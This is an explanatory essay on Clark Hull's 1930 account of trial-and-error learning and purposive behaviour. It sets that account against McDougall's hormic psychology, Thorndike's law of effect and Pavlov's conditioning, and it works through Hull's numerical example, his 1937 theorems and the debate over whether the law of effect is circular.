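# Clark Hull on purposive behaviour, and whether trial-and-error machines can be purposive

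## The dispute over purpose in psychology before 1930

Clark Leonard Hull (1884–1952) was an American psychologist who tried to derive all behaviour, including behaviour that looks intelligent, from a few laws of habit. In 1930 he argued that an organism which learns only by association can try one response after another until one succeeds, and can learn with repetition to make the successful response at once. Observers call such behaviour purposive. Hull thought the label natural enough, but he distinguished this behaviour from purpose that involves a plan. He held that a machine could also behave this way, and from 1929 onwards he and several others built machines to make the point.

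The argument belongs to an older dispute about how to tell a creature that wants something from a thing that merely moves. In 1890 William James took "the pursuance of future ends and the choice of means" as the mark of mind, in a passage that heads the chapter *Psychological Perspectives on Behavior*. In his example, iron filings drawn to a magnet will press for ever against a card in the way, whereas Romeo, if a wall separates him from Juliet, looks for a way round it. Almost everyone in the later debate accepted that contrast as a description. They disagreed about whether Romeo's movement requires a different kind of cause from the filings' movement, or only a more complicated arrangement of the same kind.

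### Thorndike's cats and the law of effect

In the 1890s Edward Thorndike, then a graduate student, shut hungry cats one at a time in small wooden crates and put food outside. The door of each crate opened when the cat did something specific, such as pulling a loop of wire or stepping on a lever. A cat new to the box clawed at the slats, bit them, tried to squeeze through the gaps and struck at anything loose, and sooner or later one of these movements happened to work the catch. Thorndike then put the cat back and timed it again. The escape times fell, with many reversals. A cat that needed two or three minutes for its first escape from an easy box might be out in under ten seconds after a couple of dozen trials. By then it had largely stopped making the useless movements, and it made the effective one soon after the door shut.

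The cats' escape times fell gradually, with no sudden and lasting drop, so Thorndike concluded that the cats had never understood the catch. In one variation, he opened the door himself whenever the cat licked or scratched itself. The cats learned to do this too, although it had no mechanical connection with the door.

Psychologists describe such learning in terms of stimulus and response. A stimulus is any event or condition, inside or outside the body, that acts on the senses, such as hunger or the sight of the bars. A response is the movement or secretion that the stimulus produces. Thorndike's law of effect, as he stated it in 1911, describes how the connection between the two changes. When an animal makes several responses to the same situation, those closely followed by satisfaction become more firmly connected with the situation, and so more likely to occur when it returns, while those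 closely followed by discomfort become less firmly connected. He was careful to define satisfaction by the animal's behaviour rather than its feelings. A satisfying state is one that the animal does nothing to avoid and often acts to maintain or renew.

The law does not require the cat to think of the food before it pulls the loop. The food comes after the pull and changes how strongly the box will evoke pulling next time. In Hull's vocabulary, an excitatory tendency is the strength with which a stimulus tends to evoke a given response, and reinforcement is the strengthening of that tendency when a reward follows the response.

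### Pavlov's conditioned reflex

The Russian physiologist Ivan Pavlov developed a second account of learning by measuring the saliva of dogs. Food in the mouth makes a dog salivate without any training. Pavlov repeatedly sounded a metronome just before he gave the food, and eventually the metronome alone made the dog salivate. He called this acquired connection a conditioned reflex because it depends on the dog's history. Pavlov used "reinforcement" to mean giving the food along with the signal, a narrower sense than the one that fits the puzzle box.

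When Pavlov kept sounding the metronome without giving food, the dog salivated less and less and eventually stopped. This is extinction, the weakening of a learned tendency when the response goes unrewarded. When he left the dog alone for a while and then sounded the metronome again, some of the salivation returned. Pavlov called this spontaneous recovery, and he inferred from it that extinction temporarily suppresses a connection rather than erasing it.

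The dog gets its food whatever it does, and it learns to give an old response to a new signal. The cat, however, has to act to get its food, and the problem is to explain how it comes to favour one act out of many. Hull's first paper of 1930 applied Pavlov's terms to the cat's kind of problem.

### McDougall's marks of purpose

William McDougall (1871–1938) thought that no account of this kind could succeed. He was a principal organiser of the British Psychological Society in 1901, according to NCpedia, and by 1930 he was teaching at Duke University in North Carolina. He called his own psychology "hormic", after a Greek word for impulse. Its central claim was that all animals strive towards goals and that this striving is a basic fact, like the law of inertia in physics.

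McDougall began his case with four outward marks that separate behaviour from mere movement. He gave them in a chapter that he added to *An Introduction to Social Psychology* a few years after its first edition of 1908. The creature persists towards an end and strives harder when it meets obstacles. It varies its means for as long as the obstacle remains. Its whole body takes part, whereas a reflex may move a single limb. When the situation recurs, it usually manages better than before, which McDougall thought no mechanical process does. His *Outline of Psychology* of 1923 extended the list to seven. It put first a certain spontaneity of movement, and it described persistence more exactly, as activity that continues after the stimulus that started it has ceased. It also added that the movements end once they have produced a particular kind of change in the animal's situation, and that the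 animal often prepares for the new situation before it arrives.

One of his examples, from 1912, shows several of the marks together. A billiard ball stays where it is put, and when it moves, the push and the cushions determine its path. A guinea-pig taken from its hole and set down on a lawn runs back. If a hand pushes it another way, it turns round as soon as the hand withdraws, and if something blocks its path, it tries to get round or over it. It keeps trying until it reaches the hole or is exhausted.

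McDougall returned to the subject in "The Hormic Psychology", the opening chapter of Murchison (1930), *Psychologies of 1930*, a collection in which each school stated its own position. There he used the marks against the most obvious mechanical theory, which treated instinctive behaviour as a chain of reflexes, each setting off the next. A dog that races across a field may be chasing prey, escaping from a bigger dog or hurrying to join a pack, so the same movements can serve different ends. A male pigeon struts, flies and calls in much the same way when it fights and when it courts. Conversely, an animal may use nearly every movement it can make in pursuit of one end. If so, an observer cannot say what the animal is doing just by listing its movements, and has to mention the goal.

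That is a good argument against fixed chains of reflexes, but a weaker one against the law of effect, which starts from varied movements and explains how some of them prevail. McDougall was a little inconsistent about Thorndike. In Murchison's volume he remarked that the law uncomfortably suggested "an effect that somehow causes its cause", but some pages later he correctly classed the same theory as strictly mechanistic, a "hedonism of the past" in which pleasure merely leaves a trace on the brain.

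McDougall therefore needed further support for inferring from the marks that no mechanism could produce them, and he found it in human experience. People know first-hand what it is to foresee a result, desire it and act to bring it about. Animals show the same outward marks, and evolution connects them to people without a break, so he reasoned that animal striving must be of the same nature as human striving. Anyone who called the animal a machine would have to either cut mankind off from the animals, as Descartes had done, or declare human effort an illusion, which McDougall thought would leave ethics with nothing to discuss.

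McDougall argued that foresight comes in degrees, in reply to the objection that a guinea-pig, let alone a single-celled creature, cannot picture the end of its action. A man who coughs to clear his throat, or reaches for water to soothe it, has only the sketchiest thought of his goal, yet nobody doubts that he acts for a purpose. In simpler creatures the anticipation grows vaguer, until perhaps only a dim expectation of some change remains. In any case, he said, the idea of the end only steers the action, and the force comes from an inborn disposition to strive.

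This reply removes one obstacle to believing in animal foresight, but it is not evidence that the foresight exists. The marks are evidence of it only if one already knows that nothing else can produce them. The same difficulty affects the five "essential facts" about striving that he listed in 1930. Three concern what an observer can see: energy goes into channels that bring the organism nearer its goal, the activity tends to continue until the organism reaches it, and then the activity stops. The other two concern the animal's inner life: an awareness of the goal, however vague, guides the activity, and progress is pleasant and failure painful. One could accept the first three and doubt both of these.

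Robert Woodworth of Columbia University raised a different objection. He saw no contradiction between purpose and ordinary causation, because a purpose has causes and effects and would be insignificant without them. McDougall replied that he too believed in causes. For him, the question was whether a cause could include foreseeing something as possible and desirable. He defined "mechanistic" purely negatively, as describing any explanation that makes no reference to the future. By this definition, a process was either mechanistic or teleological (directed to an end), but not both.

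The definition makes the two kinds of explanation mutually exclusive. Onlookers describe goal-seeking behaviour by naming its end, but the definition does not show that such behaviour must have a teleological explanation. This left Hull room to look for an explanation of the other kind. In later papers, he also took up the puzzle of how a future goal could affect present behaviour.

### Purpose without a hidden mind: Perry and Tolman

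McDougall's most famous opponent was John B. Watson, the founder of behaviourism, who wanted psychology to study only what can be observed from outside. In a public debate with Watson, published as MacDougall (1929), *Fundamentals of Psychology*, McDougall named two issues between them. One was Watson's refusal to use people's reports of their own experience. The other, which McDougall called the more important, was Watson's acceptance of "the mechanistic dogma". To many readers, the choice seemed to be between a psychology that included purposes and one that studied only behaviour.

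The Harvard philosopher Ralph Barton Perry had already proposed a solution in a series of articles between 1917 and 1921. He argued that purpose can be found in the organisation of behaviour itself. When an animal learns by trial, a general tendency, such as the search for food, persists while the animal tries different acts, and the animal keeps the act that fulfils the tendency. Perry called this capacity docility, in the old sense of being teachable, and held that it distinguished a purposive creature from a thing that reaches a result by chance.

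Edward Tolman, a psychologist at the University of California, took over the idea in 1925 and made it part of behaviourism. He defined behaviour as purposive if it persists until the animal reaches an end of a certain kind, and if the animal is ready to learn better means of reaching it. A hungry rat in a maze runs and searches until it comes to the food, and over successive days it drops the detours. In Tolman's view, a description of the rat's behaviour that left out the food would be as incomplete as one that left out the walls. The requirement that the animal be ready to learn rules out cases like a stone rolling downhill, which goes on until it reaches the bottom but never finds a quicker way down.

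McDougall and Tolman drew different conclusions from nearly the same features of behaviour, namely persistence, variation and improvement. McDougall inferred a striving mind from these features, while Tolman held that they were themselves the purpose. A machine that persisted and learned would therefore have a claim to be purposive on Tolman's definition. On McDougall's view such a machine could not exist, and if one were built, it would count against inferring a mind from these features.

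Tolman still did not favour simple mechanical theories. In *Habit Formation and Higher Mental Processes in Animals*, a review of the animal experiments of 1926, he sorted the studies into those that dealt with "relatively mechanical factors" and those, such as the studies of insight, that pointed to a new, nonmechanical view of learning. He concluded that the mechanical group had produced no particularly new conception of learning. Yet that group included a water beetle that had learned, when a drop of sweetened water fell in front of it, to go to a stick and climb out of the water for a piece of meat, so learning the way to a goal was evidently not enough to place an animal outside the group. His own maze experiments, which later became the main evidence against Hull, were still at an early stage.

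### Hull's route to the problem

McDougall observed in Murchison's volume that most psychologists who admitted that behaviour seeks goals, but still hoped for a mechanical explanation, merely implied or said that physiology would one day provide it. A few, including Hull, attempted the explanation themselves. Hull's background helps to explain why he did.

Hull first trained to be a mining engineer, but polio ended that plan while he was a student and left him unable to walk without crutches. By his own account, quoted in Beach's *Clark Leonard Hull* (1959), he then wanted work close to philosophy, in a field young enough to have room for him, with a chance "to design and work with automatic apparatus", and psychology seemed to fit. As a student at the University of Michigan he built a logic machine, a set of concentric metal plates that displayed the conclusions of syllogisms as he turned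 them. Before he began graduate work he also built an automatic machine for memory experiments, which he later used in his thesis research. At the University of Wisconsin, where he took his doctorate in 1918 and stayed to teach, he built another that did nearly all the arithmetic for the correlations in his work on aptitude tests. This experience probably made him sceptical of general claims about what machines cannot do.

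Critics of Watson were the immediate stimulus for Hull's work. *Neoconductismo y Teoría de la Gestalt* (Gondra, 2009) traces the story through Hull's notebooks, which he called his Idea Books. In 1924 Hull ran a seminar on the psychology of reasoning and recognised that any theory of thought would have to explain what gives thinking its direction. In January 1925 he heard a lecture by Kurt Koffka, a leader of the Gestalt school, which held that animals respond to organised wholes and that association could not explain intelligent behaviour. Koffka later spent much of a year at Wisconsin attacking Watson. According to Beach, this persuaded Hull that Watson's case was good but badly argued, and that he should argue it himself.

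In the spring of 1925 Hull read Wolfgang Köhler's experiments on apes, and one of them puzzled him. An ape used a short stick to pull in a longer one, then used the longer one to reach the fruit. In a note that May, Hull asked what associative mechanism could make a secondary aim, getting the long stick, serve as a path to the primary one. Gondra reports that Hull took a long time to find the answer. Thorndike's cats posed another difficulty because, as Koffka had pointed out, they did not always open the door with the same movement. By March 1926 Hull was sketching the requirements for a hypothetical "psychic machine" that would be able to think.

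Shortly before he left Wisconsin, Hull read Pavlov's *Conditioned Reflexes* in its new English translation. He could treat Pavlov's principle of conditioning and Thorndike's law of effect as parts of a design for a machine. Abram Amsel explains in his encyclopedia article *Hull, Clark L. (1884-1952)* that conditioning showed how an event in one part of such a machine could come to influence remote parts, and the law of effect showed how movements that were random at first could be selected and tied to particular stimuli.

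In 1929 Hull moved to Yale University as a research professor with no formal teaching duties. In the Idea Books he predicted that his work on the higher mental processes would depend on building machines, and that people would call him "a trifle insane" for it. He wrote that the machines might bring real insight into thought or might prove to be the final "reductio ad absurdum of a mechanistic psychology", and he was prepared for either.

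According to Beach, Hull decided at about this time that psychology is a natural science with a moderate number of primary laws, which equations can express, and that all complex behaviour must follow from those laws and the conditions in which they operate. His model was Newton's *Principia*, which he had bought and studied in the summer of 1929. Philosophers had tried to build a theory of knowledge on conscious experience and, in his opinion, had failed. He would work in the opposite direction and deduce conscious experience along with everything else: "I shall start with action—habit—and proceed to deduce all the rest".

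## How simple trial-and-error learning selects the correct response

Hull set out his mechanism in "Simple Trial-and-Error Learning", which the *Psychological Review* published in 1930. In it he considers the simplest form of the cat's problem, in which one situation evokes several single acts, the animal can perform only one at a time, and only some bring a reward.

### Rival responses to one stimulus

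Hull first had to explain why one situation should evoke several responses. He relied on redintegration, the principle that when a group of stimuli is present at a response, each of them comes to evoke that response by itself. *The Discovery of the Artificial* (Cordeschi, 1991) reconstructs his reasoning. As a hungry animal performs a series of acts, what it sees, hears and feels from its own muscles changes from one act to the next, but its hunger stays the same. Hunger is therefore a "persisting stimulus", present at every act, and becomes connected with all of them. Afterwards hunger by itself tends to evoke each of the acts, more or less strongly depending on the animal's history.

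Hull called this arrangement the divergent excitatory mechanism because several connections lead out from one stimulus. A cat cannot bite the slats and pull the loop at the same time, so the tendencies compete, and four rules determine which response occurs. The response with the strongest excitatory tendency occurs first. If no reward follows, extinction weakens that tendency. A weakened tendency partly recovers while the animal rests or does something else. If a reward follows, reinforcement strengthens the tendency.

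### Hull's numerical example

Hull worked through the case of an imaginary organism with three responses, x, y and z, whose tendencies begin at strengths of 3.0, 2.0 and 1.0 in arbitrary units. Only z brings a reward, so the organism starts with the right response as its weakest. A behaviour cycle begins when the organism meets the problem and ends when it makes z. The table gives the strengths just before each response, from Cordeschi's reprint of Hull's figures. (The reprint has 1.1 for z on the fifth trial, evidently a slip, since nothing has happened to z by then.)

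| Cycle | Trial | x | y | z | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | x |
| I | 2 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.0 | x |
| I | 3 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 1.0 | y |
| I | 4 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.0 | x |
| I | 5 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.0 | y |
| I | 6 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.0 | z |
| II | 1 | 2.2 | 1.5 | 1.3 | x |
| II | 2 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.3 | y |
| II | 3 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 1.3 | x |
| II | 4 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.3 | z |
| III | 1 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 1.6 | x |
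| III | 2 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 | z |
| IV | 1 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.9 | z |

On the first trial x is the strongest response, so the organism makes x and gets nothing. Each failure weakens a response by 0.9, which brings x down to 2.1. That is still just above y, so the organism makes x again, and x falls to 1.2. Now y is strongest, so the organism makes y. Meanwhile x regains 0.3, and y fails and drops to 1.1, so x is strongest again. The two responses alternate until both have fallen below 1.0. Then z occurs for the first time, succeeds, and gains 0.3.

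Between cycles the organism rests, and x and y recover most of the strength they have lost. The figures are consistent with about 30 per cent of each loss being permanent. In the first cycle, x fails three times and loses 2.7 in all, and it starts the second cycle 0.8 lower than it started the first. Over the four cycles, the starting strength of x drops from 3.0 to 2.2, 1.7 and 1.4, while that of z climbs from 1.0 to 1.3, 1.6 and 1.9, overtaking x between the third and fourth cycles. The number of errors per cycle falls from five to three, one and none.

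An onlooker would see the organism persist with one method, switch to another, return to the first and finally find a third, which it would reach sooner on later occasions. Hull expected observers to call this purposive, though he denied that it involved a plan. In 1935 Douglas Ellson built a machine that went through much the same stages. Nothing in the organism's sequence happens by chance; it tries x first because its past has made x strongest. Critics of trial-and-error theories often complained that an animal's first movements in a new problem are not random, but Postman (1947) noted in *The History and Present Status of the Law of Effect* that such theories do not need them to be.

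Changing the rules one at a time shows what each contributes. If failure did not weaken a response even temporarily, the organism would make x for ever and never reach z. If failure weakened x and y within a cycle but they recovered completely between cycles, the organism would still come to make z first, because each success adds 0.3 to z's strength, but not until the eighth cycle. If success added nothing to z but failure still weakened x and y from one cycle to the next, the organism would make five, three, three and one errors in the first four cycles, and would make z at once from the fifth. So with Hull's numbers, the lasting extinction of the wrong responses contributes more than the strengthening of the right one.

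This explanation depends heavily on failure weakening a response, and Thorndike came to doubt a version of that claim. In many experiments, mostly with human subjects, he and his associates announced "Right" or "Wrong" after each answer, and they found that "Wrong" did not make people less likely to repeat the answer. He concluded that punishment helps only indirectly, by making behaviour vary until the right response occurs and a reward can strengthen it. But he had compared repetition with chance, expecting each of five possible answers a fifth of the time, and people do not choose evenly. Postman reports that experimenters did find a weakening effect when they first measured how often people repeated an answer that nobody had commented on. J. M. Stephens found it clearly for initially strong connections, but not for weak ones. The finding for strong connections is more useful to Hull,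 because his mechanism needs strong wrong responses to weaken. However, being told "Wrong" is not quite the same as going without an expected meal, and Pavlov's direct work on extinction gave Hull better evidence.

Hull chose his figures only to illustrate the argument. Fixed gains of 0.3 could not continue for long, because z would grow without limit. In his later theory, each success adds less than the one before. A textbook chapter, *The Nature of Reinforcement & Its Effects On Acquisition*, gives the later formula for habit strength after N rewarded trials as 1 − 10^(−iN), where i sets the speed of learning, so strength approaches a ceiling of 1. With the chapter's value for i, 0.0305, each success adds about 7 per cent of the difference between current strength and 1.

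### What "correct" means for an automatic process

The table labels z the correct response, but the rules refer only to strengths and to what follows each act. Hull discussed what "correct" could mean in his presidential address to the American Psychological Association in September 1936. The printed version, *Mind, Mechanism, and Adaptive Behavior* (Hull, 1937), is set out like a geometry text, with thirteen theorems derived from eighteen definitions and six postulates.

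Under Definition 7, a reaction is correct, or "right", if it is a behaviour sequence "which results in reinforcement". Under Definition 8, a reaction is incorrect, or "wrong", if it results in extinction. An attempt is a stretch of behaviour that ends in either reinforcement or extinction (Definition 5). None of the definitions refers to what the organism believes or feels about its act. An observer can tell whether a reaction is correct only by watching what happens to the tendency afterwards, or by knowing enough about the situation to predict it.

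Theorem II states that the same learning process can produce both correct and incorrect reactions. In an invented example that follows the steps of Hull's proof, a hungry dog faces a lever with a painted sign above it. A touch on the leg makes the dog put out its paw, the paw presses the lever, and food arrives. After several repetitions, the sight of either the lever or the sign will make the dog put out its paw, since both were present when it was rewarded. If somebody removes the sign, the dog still paws at the lever and gets food, so its reaction to the lever is correct. If somebody instead removes the lever and leaves the sign, the dog paws at nothing, no food comes, and its reaction to the sign extinguishes, which makes that reaction incorrect. The dog acquired both habits on the same occasions and in the same way, and they differ only in whether they bring food.

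The next four theorems concern an organism in the same situation as the one in the table, but with one wrong response competing against one right response.

According to Theorem III, such an organism may make the same mistake several times in a row. The proof assumes that the wrong tendency exceeds the right one by more than a few failures can remove, so it is still stronger after the first failure. Hull admitted that this looked commonplace, but he thought it important because nothing similar follows for a falling raindrop or a pebble, which have no tendencies to reinforce or extinguish and so cannot be mistaken. In a footnote, he considered a possible counterexample: water that runs into a hollow may swing back and forth and gradually settle, rather as an animal makes a series of vain attempts and then stops. Hull held that two such phenomena are essentially the same if both follow from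 the same postulates by the same reasoning. He said that this usually can't be decided if either lacks a worked-out theory.

According to Theorem IV, an organism may vary its response even when nothing around it has changed. Repeated failure weakens the wrong tendency until it is weaker than the right one, and the same surroundings then evoke a different act. Hull considered this the classic case of a spontaneity that people since the Middle Ages had thought inconceivable without consciousness. He explained that only the external situation has stayed the same, since each failure has altered the organism.

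Theorem V gives the result of the 1930 paper without numbers. After enough attempts, the organism may make the correct response every time. Once the correct response has been rewarded, it gains strength, while the wrong one recovers a little during the pause between attempts. If the recovery is no faster than the gain, the correct response stays ahead. If it is faster, the wrong response takes over again until repeated failure makes it weaker than the correct one, and the two keep alternating. But Hull had assumed in Postulate 5 that part of every gain and every loss is permanent, so each alternation leaves the wrong response a little weaker and the correct one a little stronger, until the correct one stays ahead permanently.

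In Theorem VI, an organism gives up even though it has the right response in its repertoire. In the 1930 table, the failures of x and y leave z at 1.0, so the organism is bound to reach it. By 1937 Hull assumed that extinction spreads, so that the failure of one response also weakens others that are active at the time or soon afterwards. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that a tendency must reach 0.5 to produce a response, that the wrong tendency starts at 2.0 and the right one at 0.7, and that each failure weakens the wrong one by 0.4 and the right one by 0.1. After four failures, the wrong tendency has fallen to 0.4, which is too weak to produce a response. The right one no longer has a competitor, but it has fallen to 0.3 and is also too weak, so the attempts stop.

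Hull defined discouragement as this kind of weakening, in which failures of one response reduce the power of another. He singled out the theorem because nobody had yet tested it experimentally. This mattered to him because, he conceded, theorists tend to choose postulates that yield the facts they already know, which makes their reasoning partly circular. He thought this fault was temporary if the postulates went on to predict something new that proved true. His example was Copernicus's theory, which implied that Venus has phases like the moon's. Copernicus could not have seen them, but Galileo later did. Theorems III to V redescribe what anyone can see in a puzzle box. Theorem VI is riskier because it predicts that an animal can fail at a task it is able to do, and that this should happen when its wrong habits are strong and its right one is barely established.

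### Does selection require knowledge?

Hull reports that the chief objection to Theorem V is the question of how the organism can know which reaction to choose. The argument is roughly that, to pick the right response, the organism has to tell it apart from the others. It cannot do so by strength, because the right response is weaker than the wrong ones at the start. It must therefore recognise the response as right, which requires some awareness of the end that the response serves.

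The table shows what is wrong with this objection. When z first occurs, on the sixth trial, it occurs because x and y have fallen to 0.9 and 0.5 while z is still at 1.0, not because z is right. If the organism had possessed a fourth response, also useless, with a strength of 1.1, it would have tried that one before z. The first success comes by elimination, and the five errors before it show that the organism does not yet know which response is right. The reward makes a difference only afterwards, by leaving z at 1.3 for the next cycle. By the fourth cycle the organism goes straight to z as though it knew the answer, because its earlier failures and successes have left z at 1.9 and x at 1.4. One could call that difference in strength a kind of knowledge, but it is a product of the selection, and the objection depends on knowledge that exists before the selection.

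So Hull had a sound reply to the claim that selection is impossible without foreknowledge. The reply does not show that cats lack foreknowledge, or that they solve their problems the way his organism does. Hull also accepted that the process can only select among responses the organism already makes, so repeated failure would not have produced z if it had been missing at the start.

Some critics objected that a reward cannot strengthen a response that came before it. This was the complaint behind McDougall's remark about an effect that causes its cause. Thorndike answered that the bodily process underlying the connection has not quite died away when the reward comes, so the reward acts on something present. Hull made the same idea his first postulate, that the activity a stimulus sets up in the nervous system outlasts the stimulus and fades gradually. Postman observed that an experimenter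 can only detect a reward's influence the next time the situation arises, so experiments measure its effect on later behaviour. He thought the physiological explanations were speculative, but the logical difficulty disappears if the strengthening happens during or after the reward.

### Is the law of effect circular?

The definitions create a more serious difficulty. Under Definition 7, a reaction is correct if it leads to reinforcement. Under Definition 1, in effect, a state of affairs is reinforcing if it strengthens the connections between the stimuli and reactions that occur close to it in time. Together, they imply that a correct reaction is one whose result strengthens it. Theorem V can then seem to mean only that the response that grows stronger will grow stronger.

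Postman made this charge against the law of effect in general. He wrote that a critic could reword Thorndike's behavioural definition of a satisfying state as "The animal does what it does because it does it". He thought the parody slightly unfair, but he agreed that experimenters could usually tell whether something was satisfying only by seeing whether animals learned from it, and that they could not then cite the satisfaction as the cause of the learning. Thorndike and his associates had assumed that the word "Right" or a small sum of money was satisfying. In his later writings Thorndike attributed the strengthening to an "O.K. reaction", an unknown process in the neurones that could strengthen useless connections as well as useful ones. Postman pointed out that this process had no measurable properties, so a psychologist could infer it only after the learning had happened.

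Postman thought the law of effect could avoid circularity and make definite predictions if psychologists said that a reward must reduce some tension or need, and if they could measure that need separately. Hull had proposed such a theory by 1943. He held that reinforcement depends on reducing a need, meaning a lack of something necessary for survival, such as food or water, or a serious departure from the best temperature or other conditions. Other stimuli could become reinforcing if they regularly accompanied the reduction of a need. This account is not circular, because an experimenter can create a need, for example by depriving a rat of water, without teaching the animal anything. But it was far from established as a theory of all learning, and Postman thought the evidence for it covered a narrow range of cases, most of them in animals.

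Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, replied to Postman in *On the Circularity of the Law of Effect* (1950) that the law had many difficulties but was not circular. He accepted for the sake of argument the definition that looks most suspicious, that a reinforcer is a stimulus that increases the strength of the responses just before it. A definition is circular if it explains a term using other terms that depend on it, but one can explain "stimulus", "response" and "strength" without mentioning reinforcement. A proof is circular if it assumes what it sets out to prove, but psychologists on both sides were running experiments to test the law, which would be pointless if anyone took it to be true by definition.

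He recognised that this did not remove the discomfort. Whenever an animal acts, something changes as a result, if only the feeling in its muscles. If the act then becomes more frequent, a determined theorist can always call that change a reinforcer, so the law can never fail. Meehl answered by describing how an observer might discover reinforcers from scratch.

He imagined a Martian who has never felt a need and who watches a rat in a T-shaped maze. At first the rat turns left and right about equally often, but after a number of runs it nearly always turns right. The Martian looks for effects that a right turn has and a left turn does not. Turning right twists the rat's body to the right and brings it closer to a green wall, the North Pole and a dynamo across the campus. It also leads the rat to a knotty wooden box and a cup of sunflower seeds. The Martian varies these one by one with other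 rats and discovers that only the seeds matter, and that they matter much less to a rat that has recently eaten.

The Martian knows that seeds strengthen right turns in this maze. He then finds that hungry rats will also learn to pull chains, press levers and roll marbles for seeds. He tries other reinforcers and finds that each also strengthens many different responses. He can now propose that anything that reinforces one learnable response will reinforce all the others, which Meehl called the Weak Law of Effect. This is an empirical claim, because a single stimulus that strengthened one learnable response but had no effect on another would count against it. The Martian might also suppose that animals learn only through such reinforcers. Meehl called this the Strong Law of Effect and described it as a "rash inductive leap". Like the weak law, it could turn out to be false.

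Meehl required that a "learnable" response should already have proved learnable in some other way, so that a theorist could not dismiss every failure by saying that the response was not learnable. He allowed exceptions, such as a very hungry cat that has to carry a piece of fresh liver across a room and drop it in a box before it gets any food. The cat can learn to carry things, but it will eat the liver first. In such cases, he said, the experimenter can point to the response that interferes.

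Meehl's argument also justifies the term "correct". An experimenter who has learned from the maze that seeds strengthen right turns can put a hungry rat in a new box with a chain, a lever and a wheel, where only the wheel delivers seeds. He can then say in advance that turning the wheel is the correct response and that the rat will eventually do it first. This prediction may fail, so it isn't true by definition. Hull had already allowed for this in 1937. His third postulate says that a characteristic combination of a stimulus and a reaction always marks a reinforcing state, and that observation and experiment must establish which combination goes with which drive. For a hungry animal, the obvious candidate is food and eating, and a psychologist can see whether a rat is eating without first seeing what it learns.

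If the law is a factual claim, evidence may show that it is false. Balkenius reports in *Biological Learning and Artificial Intelligence* that students of animal learning no longer consider its laws general, and instead explain behaviour by a large set of interacting learning mechanisms and innate behaviours. This counts against the Weak Law as a statement about every reinforcer and every learnable response, and against Hull's hope of a few primary laws. Hull's account of the puzzle box could still be correct, because it requires only that the particular reward strengthens the particular acts, which experimenters can check for each species and task.

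### What settles which response is right

In Hull's table, z is the correct response only because Hull stipulated that a reward follows it, just as Thorndike made licking correct for some of his cats. Suppose somebody changes the problem after the fourth cycle so that y brings the reward instead of z. This makes z a mistake without altering the organism's habits, so it still begins with z at 2.2, x at 1.4 and y at 1.2. By the same rules, it makes z, then x, then z again, and reaches y on the fourth trial.

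Correctness in Hull's sense therefore depends on the act, on how the surroundings connect acts with outcomes, as Theorem II showed with the lever and the sign, and on which outcomes can reinforce. In animals, evolution has presumably determined much of what can reinforce. Herbert Spencer argued in the nineteenth century that natural selection had made beneficial things pleasant, since animals that enjoyed what harmed them would not have survived. Hull's 1943 account of needs likewise ties reward to survival. In a machine, the builder chooses which outcomes reinforce, which later critics took as a sign that the machine's purposes are borrowed from the builder.

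Even in animals, what is rewarding only approximately matches what is beneficial, and where the two differ, correctness under Hull's Definition 7 depends on the reward. If a poisoned bait strengthened the acts that led to it before it did the animal any noticeable harm, those acts would be correct by this definition.

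## Purposive behaviour and purpose involving a plan

On the last two pages of his first 1930 paper, which Cordeschi quotes, Hull considered what to call the behaviour in his table. The organism shows "the persistence of effort at solution by means of varied response". When an animal or a person does this, observers generally call it purposive or intelligent, meaning that it is something "psychic or mental", unlike the working of "ordinary automatic machines". Hull answered that, if his derivation was correct, such behaviour follows from the principles of association. He added that psychologists who watch an animal learn by simple trial and error may judge it purposive, but that it does not show the "type of purpose involving a plan". Building a machine that could plan or have insights would take "a radically new order of automaticity", which Hull thought possible in principle.

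Cordeschi quotes no definition of a plan from the paper, and the phrase about automaticity does not provide one. *Hull, Clark L. (1884-1952)* records that Hull had already used almost the same words in his notebooks to describe psychic machines in general. He thought these machines might change engineering as much as steam engines and electricity had. In 1931 he and the engineer Robert Krueger used the phrase again in a paper about a circuit that imitated the conditioned reflex. The new order seems to have included any machine that learned, whether or not it planned, so the difference between the two kinds of purpose must depend on what a plan is.

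### Real purpose or an observer's label?

It is also unclear how literally Hull meant the word "purposive". He may have meant that an animal which varies its responses until one works has a real purpose, though a simpler one than a planner's. Or he may have meant that "purposive" is only how observers describe the behaviour, and that association fully explains it.

The second interpretation has some support, since Hull introduced the word as one that other people used and was mainly interested in the derivation. Other theorists who relied on reinforcement took a similar attitude, at least as George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram described them in *Images and Plans*, the first chapter of a 1960 book that criticised this tradition. According to the chapter, psychologists can "acknowledge the apparently purposive nature of behavior" once they include reinforcing stimuli in their description.

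On the other hand, the phrase "type of purpose" suggests that there are other types. In his later papers, Hull also treats words like "purpose" as names for real things. In his presidential address of 1936, he said that one of the facts a theory must explain is that organisms behave purposively "in that they strive for goals or values". He claimed to have derived from association a "genuine freedom" and a "low but genuine form of insight". Cordeschi notes that in 1942 Hull said a mechanism he had worked out after the first 1930 paper made the organism "hormic and purposive". "Hormic" was McDougall's own word. Deriving a property does not show that it is unreal, just as explaining a gas's temperature by the motion of its molecules does not show that the gas has no temperature.

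These later statements show Hull's general attitude, but he had added to the mechanism by then, so they cannot settle what he thought of the simple organism in 1930. The passage from that year supports only three claims: observers call the behaviour purposive, association is enough to produce it, and it involves no plan. Hull does not say there that the observers are wrong. To read him as exposing purpose as an illusion, or as finding a little striving inside the organism, is to go beyond the passage. The safest interpretation is that the behaviour has a real pattern, persistence with variation, and that "purposive" describes this pattern without specifying its cause. Whichever interpretation is right, what is true of the animal is also true of a machine that works by the same rules.

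Hull drew a similar distinction in his 1937 definitions, without using the word "plan". Seeking (Definition 4) is behaviour that shifts to varied acts after frustration, all under one drive, such as hunger. Striving (Definition 11) also shifts to varied acts, but an "intent" directs them all towards the same reinforcing state of affairs. By an intent, Hull meant a small part of the final, rewarded response that occurs early in the sequence. He similarly distinguished two reactions to failure. Discouragement requires only unsuccessful attempts, whereas disappointment requires a specific expectation, as when monkeys that had worked for one food refused another that the experimenter had secretly substituted.

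Under the 1937 rules, the organism with responses x, y and z seeks, and it could become discouraged. It cannot strive or be disappointed, because nothing in it corresponds to one reward rather than another. But Hull did not use "purpose" consistently. *Knowledge and Purpose as Habit Mechanisms*, his second paper of 1930, defined the purpose mechanism as a stimulus that persists through a whole sequence of acts. The simple organism's hunger meets that definition.

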